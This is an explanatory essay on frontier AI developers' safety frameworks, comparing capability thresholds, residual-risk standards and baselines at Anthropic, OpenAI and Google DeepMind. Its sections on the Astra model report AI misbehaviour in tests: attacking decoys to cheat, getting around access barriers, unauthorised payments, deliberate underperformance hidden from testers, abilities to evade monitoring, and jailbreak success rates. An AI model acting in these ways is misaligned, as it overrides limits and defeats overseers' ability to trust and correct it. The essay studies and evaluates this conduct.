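Developers have also set thresholds before they understood the threat. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint instead. A model that reached it would no longer automatically need the stricter safeguards, but Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered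 called for those safeguards.

### From a test result to a finding

Because attackers try to get around refusals, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should also retrain the model as an attacker might. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release.

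For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the scores along with other evidence, including weaknesses in the tests. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a slower investigation, such as a laboratory study or a review by outside specialists. A high score doesn't settle the question, but the group may clear a model with a low score without looking further. The most harmful tests are therefore those that are too hard or badly run, because they can give a capable model a low score.

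Google DeepMind adds a margin for the time between tests. Its "alert thresholds" are supposed to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose, with invented figures, that the critical level corresponds to 80 points on a test, that scores rise by 2 points a month, and that the company tests every six months. The alert must then go off at

80 − (2 × 6) = 68 points.

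If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the company has to lower the alert to 56 or test more often. Google DeepMind provides for both. When a model sets off an alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. They may also reset the alert if they judge that the model is still far from that level and its risks remain acceptable. Resetting the alert makes sense when the test was too easy, but it also lets the company change its own threshold after a model has reached it.

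Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, called a tracked capability level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes this addition but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

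Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, tests were supposed to flag a model before it reached a capability threshold, with a buffer of six times in *effective compute*. This measure combines the computation used in training with gains from better algorithms. The company tested again after each fourfold increase, so a model that was just short of being flagged in one test should still be below the threshold at the next. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The October 2024 policy replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect test results.

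An alert threshold also stops being useful once every new model scores near the maximum, because the test can no longer measure further progress. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) quoted Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", which made the company less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model.

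A developer can add a higher threshold with harder tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define at least one level of risk that the model has not reached. Anthropic had similarly promised to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. It dropped that commitment in March 2025 because abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

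### When tests cannot rule a threshold out

If the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on what the developer has to prove. From October 2024, Anthropic required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If it could not, the model had to get stricter safeguards, even if nobody had shown that the model needed them.

The rule first made a difference with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, Anthropic asked participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. A group with Claude Sonnet 4,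 a less capable model released the same day, scored 42%.

This trial could not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. But participants who used the model scored two and a half times as high as those who did not, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards, and kept Sonnet 4 at the level below. ASL-3 includes filters that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter protection of the weights. Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 precautionary and provisional.

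Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under pressure from a state. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable for this threat, but the change relaxed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it for the first time.

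Filters added on suspicion alone block some legitimate biologists and use computing power, and the danger they guard against may not exist. But failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold could be far worse, because adding filters later would not undo an epidemic. HSE likewise expects stricter precautions where the uncertainty is large and the harm irreversible. OpenAI followed the same reasoning in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence, and again in August 2026, when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Google DeepMind has written such a rule into its lower level for misalignment, which a model reaches if the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control. Its biological and cyber levels have no such wording.

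gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that, without a precautionary rule, developers will tend to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, because conclusive evidence is slow and expensive to gather. It proposes intermediate warning levels, at which suggestive evidence would be enough to require action. The article also reports that Anthropic introduced measures for both of its biological thresholds with Claude Mythos 5, although the company had found that the model met only the lower one.

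In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge so easily that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were meant to help, but they took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time the results came in. The current version of the policy requires each Risk Report to discuss whether Anthropic believes that a model has crossed a threshold. This is weaker than requiring Anthropic to make an affirmative case that the model has not crossed it, and the precaution now seems to depend more on the company's usual practice than on what its policy requires.

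### The threshold Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic has used three definitions of its upper biological threshold since March 2025. The first was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The company replaced this definition in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026, and rewrote the replacement on 26 May. The May wording is still in force in version 3.4.

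| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| The task | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons | Go all the way from design to use of a novel weapon, which would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred specialists |
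| Possible damage | Far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic said the change would "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording gives testers a clearer question than "significantly help", which has no obvious cut-off, because they can at least compare a model's work with a leading specialist's. Anthropic also lowered the level of damage that counts, which makes the threshold easier to cross in that respect.

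The threshold became harder to cross in the more important respect. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a model may now provide significant help and still not meet it. This matters for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed under the old wording. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial digest of that assessment, the model gave specific information that "saves even experts substantial time". It is debatable whether that counts as significant help towards a novel weapon, but it plainly falls short of replacing the expert.

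Zvi objects that the new version considers only this path and ignores other ways a model could help produce novel weapons. The clearest example is a weapons programme that already employs one of the few hundred specialists. If a model made that specialist twice as productive, the danger would grow, but the model would not meet the definition because the programme would not have needed to recruit anyone. The 2025 wording covered this case well because it referred to state programmes.

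Anthropic relies mostly on experts' judgement to decide whether a model can do a specialist's work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, used public evidence to examine one such decision. It agrees that the model probably fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, but estimates that the decisive evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The experts looked for strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice, none of which is easy to score.

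The reviewers also suspected that one of the automated tests, which involved modeling and designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its biological and chemical findings, although it had given third parties a version similar to the final model to assess for other risks. The conclusion may well be right, but so few opinions are weak evidence for a claim about a possible pandemic.

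The rewrite probably changed little about Anthropic's safeguards in the short run, because Anthropic had protected Mythos 5 against both kinds of threat anyway. It may matter more later. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect the weights of models above the threshold even against well-resourced attackers, though it does not promise to meet that standard alone. A threshold that is harder to cross delays when this recommendation applies.

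### Can ability stand in for risk?

Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model before release, when it can still withhold it, but can count attacks only afterwards. The developer also knows far more about its model than about the world's terrorists. Lawmakers have largely accepted this reasoning. California's Senate Bill 53 requires thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the EU's code calls for measurable tiers based on capabilities and lets companies add estimates of risk.

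Critics object that an ability harms nobody until somebody uses it. In simplified form, the deaths that a model adds each year through one kind of attack are

A × r × Δs × D,

where A is the number of attempts a year, r the share of attackers who get usable help despite the safeguards, Δs the increase in their chance of success, and D the number of deaths in a successful attack. Capability tests mainly provide evidence about Δs. Suppose that a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, that half of the attackers get its help, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. With ten attempts a year, the model adds

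10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths a year.

With one attempt every ten years, it adds 1. The test results and the finding about the threshold are the same in both cases.

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that the number of attempted attacks is not fixed. Attacks with biological weapons have been rare partly because they are difficult, and a model that makes them easier may tempt people who would never have tried otherwise. Relying on a low past rate could then lead developers to dangerously underestimate the risk. OpenAI similarly notes that some new risks may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never happened. This is a good reason to be cautious about historical data, but it does not help anyone estimate whether there will be one attempt a year or fifty.

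Google DeepMind tests what a model can do in its reference scenarios before it considers the attackers. It does this even though its biological threshold refers to "expected harm", which strictly speaking depends on how many people attack. If the model reaches a threshold, the company may take into account how often people have attempted such misuse and how severe the results were, and require stronger or weaker safeguards accordingly. If the model is below every threshold, the company skips this step and deems the risk acceptable, on the grounds that the model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to serious harm.

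A capability threshold can be a poor stand-in for risk if many people try to cause harm. In the example above, a weaker model that raised the chance of success by only 0.4 percentage points would also add 100 expected deaths a year if there were 50 attempts. That model might well fall below the threshold, and nobody would then have to estimate the number of attempts.

Even the evidence about Δs depends on a theory of what makes an attack difficult. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on *tacit knowledge*, the hands-on skill that people supposedly cannot learn from instructions. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case suggests that developers should test whether tacit knowledge is a barrier before they rely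 on it. It does not show that an amateur with a chatbot could start an epidemic, because making an explosive differs from growing and spreading a virus.

A capability threshold could still work as a proxy for risk if the developer set it low enough to keep the risk small under any plausible number of attackers. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise companies to choose a limit on risk first and use it to help set the capability threshold. American nuclear regulators first chose limits on deaths, then set a limit on damage to a reactor's core to stand in for them. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain capability thresholds but no corresponding limit on deaths, so an outsider cannot check whether the thresholds are low enough.

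## How much risk may remain after safeguards

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its release depends on whether the risk remaining after safeguards is small enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to an outright ban. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is only a conditional pause, and OpenAI released a model at that level in September 2026.

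### The standards compared

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff first list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to that harm. They choose safeguards for each one, then decide how to measure each safeguard and what "efficacy threshold" it must reach. All this goes into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group considers the report together with the model's capabilities, the threat model and the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, though the board can reverse it.

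The list of things the group must consider does not include benefits. The framework often mentions them, but as a reason to build safeguards. Formally, a model that could speed up cancer research faces the same test as one that writes advertising slogans. In that respect the standard resembles HSE's upper limits on the risk of death, except that OpenAI has never said where its limit lies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, promised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" risks. The framework gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, and OpenAI warns readers not to treat the examples as a checklist.

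OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, commits the company not to deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels" after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must estimate the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It must also record why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is useful because it makes the company consider in advance what would change its mind. But the framework does not set a maximum acceptable probability of harm. Its only example of a safety margin is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI cannot rule that out.

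Before 2026, Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" and used its safety levels to define what that meant. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on LessWrong, before Anthropic released a model at the ASL-3 level, it wanted an analysis of how an adversary could misuse the model, several layers of protection, and red-teaming (attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards) showing that bad actors were "highly unlikely" to succeed in using the model to cause a catastrophe. Testers can try to disprove that claim, even though it doesn't specify a numerical probability.

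Anthropic's earlier policy referred to a level of risk. Under its current policy, Anthropic looks instead at the change in risk, seeking a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Because Anthropic also weighs benefits in its Risk Reports, it could in principle accept more residual risk from a sufficiently useful model than from a less useful one.

Once a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical capability level, staff prepare a safety case, which a governance body inside the company must find adequate before general release. The body judges whether safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. Meta sorted models into three levels in the policy that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered in December 2025. It would release a model only at the lowest level, where the model gives no significant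 help towards a catastrophic scenario. At the next level, Meta would keep the model inside the company until safeguards reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the company would stop development.

| Policy | Test for release | Main evidence | Do benefits count? | What would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Safeguards Report | Not among the listed factors | A finding that safeguards fall short |
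| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk within "acceptable levels" | Estimates of severity and probability; written justification | Not in the test | Risk above a level that OpenAI does not state |
| Anthropic, before 2026 | Risks "below acceptable levels" | Threat analysis, layered safeguards, red-teaming | Not in the safeguard test | Red-teamers who can get catastrophic help |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Strong argument" that harm will not become significantly more likely | Risk Report | Yes | An argument that the company's own leaders find too weak |
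| Google DeepMind | Added likelihood of severe harm at an acceptable level | Safety case | Not in the test | A safety case that an internal body finds inadequate |
| Meta, December 2025 | No significant help towards a catastrophic scenario | Tests against threat scenarios | The level depends on the help given | Significant help that remains after safeguards |

Meta's rule and Anthropic's old one are the easiest to fail, because each describes something that testers could observe. The others depend on whether the right people inside the company are satisfied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines what the companies have committed to do, scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For residual risk, the companies have mostly committed to following a procedure.

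### Safety cases without a limit

A nuclear operator writes a safety case to show that its plant meets targets set by someone else. AI developers have adopted safety cases without such targets, so they have to establish both how much risk there is and how much is acceptable.

OpenAI's Safeguards Report works much like a safety case, although the company does not call it one. Every plausible known route to severe harm needs at least one claim that deals with it. Against malicious users, OpenAI can claim that they cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a model that acts on its own, it has five possible claims:

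- The model is not capable of causing the harm without a human.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out.
- Human and automated oversight would catch it.
- The system around it gives it no means of doing the damage.

Critics can also use the list to see which claims a developer can no longer make about a given model. A model that reaches the Critical cyber level can attack hardened systems without human help, so OpenAI could not rely on the first claim for Astra.

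In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it wanted structured safety documentation before it continued any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. This means that when OpenAI released Astra 25 days earlier, it relied on a safety argument that it would not itself have considered as rigorous as a nuclear safety case.

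### Four weeks in August

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its safety tests, pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

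The two-week pause in training had a different cause, the breach at Hugging Face, and it covered some of Astra's own training. OpenAI held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer and restarted the main one of these on 28 August. It declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

It is hard to say whether this counts as the halt that the framework requires, because every example of a safeguard in the framework is for the High level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level when the update had been announced and not yet published. OpenAI can answer that it specified stricter requirements in August and paused the work that failed to meet them. According to OpenAI, a significant number of workloads were still on hold in mid-August,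 while some Astra training and testing went ahead under the new requirements. This was a serious and expensive response, but the company wrote the Critical standard while it was deciding whether Astra met it, and has never published that standard in a form that would let outsiders check the safeguards against it.

The system card describes the capabilities that the safeguards had to contain. In the browser test, Astra developed a working attack in 29 hours without any ideas from OpenAI's experts. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed 12 more hours to defeat the official release. Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI based its judgment on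 the browser result, which was more worrying than Irregular's. Its catastrophic scenarios included a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions.

### Evidence about malicious users

In the system card, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other AI models had been instructed to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training.

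OpenAI switched off the filters and other safeguards that surround Astra in normal use, so the test understates how well the whole system resists attacks. But part of the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, from 59% to 91.5%, may be due to the prompts having been designed to beat older models. The test covered five kinds of request, and Astra did worst on cyber, the one area in which it had reached the Critical level. It refused 98.2% of the most severe biological prompts, up from 10.3%.

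OpenAI also tested the model and its safeguards together, which is closer to what an attacker would face. Known cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on the benchmark. Automated searches found some new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet the company's criteria. In biology, the non-profit SecureBio found that the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

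These results don't show how much a patient attacker could get. To test persistence, OpenAI used attackers that adapted over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure. OpenAI still expects any model of this kind to have some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

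Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. This restriction may have reduced the risk more than the refusals did. OpenAI planned to extend some of these functions to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. According to the system card, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building a demonstration exploit of the kind defenders use to confirm a flaw, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. OpenAI also makes the model more cautious for accounts that it considers risky.

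For vetted users, safety therefore depends mainly on the vetting. OpenAI recognises that an attacker might take over a trusted account, and requires stronger account security from individual members. It also expects to loosen the restrictions. It warned that the safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and said it wanted to let defenders do more. The formal test leaves out the model's benefits, but they plainly influence how strict the company makes its safeguards.

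### Evidence about the model itself

For the decoy tests, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark, so that a model unable to solve its task might cheat by attacking the decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs.

How much a result of zero proves depends on the number of runs. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the arithmetic Butler and Finelli applied to software. A widely used model may face similar situations many thousands of times. OpenAI also notes that the test covered only two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

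Astra did well, but not perfectly, in other tests. When it ran into a barrier at work, such as a message denying it access, it tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, against 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these cases involved low stakes. In simulated office work with the normal instructions, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, 3% of the time, down from 8%. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and got about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour. These results consistently support the claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. However, the predecessor attacked decoys in more than half of the runs, so improving on it is a modest standard.

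OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test and hide it when told to, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch such behaviour reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test whether it would succeed in realistic tasks. OpenAI stresses that these weaknesses appeared mostly when testers asked for them, and says it saw no sign that Astra could completely hide complex reasoning.

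The decoy test is reassuring only if the model behaved as it would have outside a test. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no evidence that Astra was deceiving its testers. But of the five claims OpenAI could make about a model acting on its own, it could no longer claim that the model lacked the ability, and its claim about oversight had become weaker. OpenAI therefore had to rely more on the model's good behaviour.

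### From 91.5% to "sufficiently minimized"

A risk estimate would have to turn the refusal rate into the share of attackers who get usable help, the *r* in the formula for expected deaths. That share is not 8.5%. Attackers can try again, which raises it. If every attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten got past the model's own refusals would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

If a model refuses 85% of attempts to get around its safeguards, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one trick will often resist similar ones, and OpenAI can ban an account after a few tries.

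Filters push the share down. Suppose, with an invented figure, that they catch 99% of the harmful answers that the model fails to refuse. Then the chance that a single attempt succeeds is

(1 − 0.915) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.085%.

If a model refuses 91.5% of harmful requests and filters catch 99% of the rest, a harmful request has a 0.085% chance of getting through. With an 85% refusal rate, the chance would be 0.15%, less than twice as high. But if the filters caught only 90%, the chance would be 0.85% even with the 91.5% refusal rate, ten times as high as with the better filters. The quality of the filters can matter far more than the difference between refusal rates of 85% and 91.5%.

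The calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, and they may not. A prompt that disguises a harmful request well enough to get past the model's refusals may also get past the filter. OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from the filters to make them less likely to fail together. The 91.5% figure alone does not show how often both layers fail on the same prompt.

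Even with a reliable value for *r*, a developer would still have to estimate the formula's other terms and set a limit. OpenAI published neither the estimates nor a limit for Astra. According to the system card, an internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The published version leaves out details that could help attackers, which is reasonable. The step from 91.5% to "sufficiently minimized" therefore rests on the judgement of the advisory group and the leadership, who may have had good grounds for it.

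OpenAI has published no rule under which Astra would have failed with a refusal rate of 85%. The company's framework requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so it may have set one internally, but the system card reports the refusal rates without a threshold. A rate of 85% would have been worse than Astra's actual result, since it is below the confidence interval for that result, but OpenAI could still have presented it as a rise of 26 points over the previous model.

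A later release suggests that OpenAI has no general floor at that level. On 22 September the company added two cheaper models to the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the same cyber jailbreaks, and OpenAI gave it the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 generation. A good defence of this is that GPT-6 Sol is only at the High level in cybersecurity, and a weaker model needs less protection. But then the acceptable refusal rate depends on a model's capability, and OpenAI has not published how the two are related.

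### The argument for judgement

OpenAI once had a clearer rule. Under the beta version of its framework, from December 2023, it could deploy a model only if the model scored "medium" or lower on its risk scale with safeguards in place. In the current version, OpenAI calls rerunning the capability tests on a safeguarded model a flawed approach. A model that refuses every question on a weapons test gets a low score, even if one good jailbreak could bring the ability back, so the score doesn't show how well the safeguards would hold up.

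OpenAI now relies on layers of safeguards, on the theory that an attacker who gets past one will meet another. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, emphasizes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. On this view, a pass mark for any single layer would be arbitrary. A refusal rate depends heavily on which prompts the testers choose, so a company could meet a fixed target by choosing easier ones. A stronger model with excellent filters might also miss the target for no good reason.

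This argument works against a pass mark for refusals, but much less well against a limit on risk for the whole system. Aircraft and reactors also have many layers of protection, and their engineers combine the layers in a fault tree and compare the total risk with a target. OpenAI currently lacks the failure data to do this. Without that data, nobody can show how much risk remains, which is a reason to be cautious about the word "sufficiently".

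If a company does not say beforehand what would count as failure, it has to interpret bad results after it has spent months and a great deal of money on the model. OpenAI also has future income at stake, since according to Fortune (2026) it regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The delay and the restricted launch show that revenue did not decide everything. OpenAI may have been right that Astra's better behaviour made up for the weaker monitoring, but an outsider cannot tell how much worse the monitoring results would have had to be to stop the release.

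A developer could state now what would count as failure, without waiting for a full estimate of the risk. In its framework, OpenAI suggests measures such as how often red-teamers succeed with given resources and how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak. OpenAI could announce before testing that it will not release a Critical model if a skilled team finds a broadly usable jailbreak within, say, 1,000 hours. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, like aviation's 100 failure conditions, but it would set a test that a model could fail.

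OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This should make the evidence more trustworthy than it was for Astra. The assessors will be able to check whether a figure like 91.5% is right, but unless OpenAI tells them what result would be too low, they will have to decide for themselves whether it is high enough.

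## Risk measured against a baseline or against rivals

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers which dangerous models other companies have deployed and how well those companies protect them. A model could therefore pass with safeguards that would have failed if rivals had been more careful. This would look strange in most other industries. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. But they count at least six AI developers whose safety frameworks refer to rivals' models in some way.

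### Absolute and marginal risk

*Absolute risk* is the total chance of a given harm, p₁. *Marginal risk* is the amount by which a model changes that chance from a stated baseline, p₁ − p₀, where p₀ is the chance of the harm in the baseline the developer chooses.

A company that limits absolute risk and one that limits marginal risk can reach opposite decisions. Suppose one company accepts an absolute risk of at most 5 in 10,000 a year, and another accepts a marginal risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, measured against the risk on the day before the release. The chances below are invented and given per 10,000 a year.

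| Situation | Before release | After release | Absolute limit of 5 | Marginal limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have already released dangerous models | 8 | 8.5 | Fails | Passes |
| Nobody has released anything similar | 1 | 3 | Passes | Fails |

In the first situation, the risk stays at 8, well over the limit, even if a company holds its model back. The company can fairly complain that it is being restricted because of other companies' recklessness. But if every company reasons this way, none of them has to reduce the risk. In the second situation, the absolute limit allows the first company to triple the risk and use up half of the remaining room.

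Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal limits for harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase stated in absolute numbers, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. For a new danger, such as a model that escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats loss of control as a special case for the same reason. For other threats, it first estimates the risk without language models, from historical rates, incident reports and expert opinion, and then estimates how much the models add.

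In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses "absolute" more narrowly, to mean the residual risk from its own models. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models.

### What developers compare a model with

Marginal risk is popular partly because it is easier to measure. Testers can give one group the model and another group something else, then compare the results. The difference depends on what the second group gets. In Anthropic's trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 38 points higher than those using the internet alone, but only 21 points higher than those using Claude Sonnet 4.

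Developers have chosen very different baselines. The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon comes from Williams and colleagues' survey of October 2025.

| Developer and subject | Baseline | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological weapons (High) | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Its own researchers, and the pace of progress, in 2024 | No |
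| Anthropic, novel weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | No |
| Google DeepMind, security of weights | Other public models with weaker security | Yes |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | Yes |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Yes |

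Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, though it may include technology from as late as 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which kind they used. Anthropic, for instance, named no year in its February 2026 threshold for novel weapons and added the reference to 2023 later.

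Under Meta's baseline, a model reaches the critical threshold if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, an attacker can use either, so on a literal reading neither model meets the definition. Each company could then defend its own model as acceptable by pointing to the other's. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

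A baseline can be ambiguous even when it doesn't include rivals. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model can reach if the overall rate of progress doubles. In July 2026 the company considered a case in which progress stayed steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. AI would then be accelerating research dramatically compared with a world without those tools, but progress would be no faster than in previous years. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend might just continue.

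The choice matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take the weights back once people have copied them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the scrutiny of an open release on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on models that add little risk. But as closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous abilities would get less scrutiny, even though it would help an attacker just as much.

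### Small increases that add up

Suppose that the yearly chance of some attack is 10 in 10,000, and that five companies release models one after another, each adding 10% to the risk left by the one before. The risk rises to 11, then 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 and finally 16.1 in 10,000. In total it has grown by a factor of

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61,

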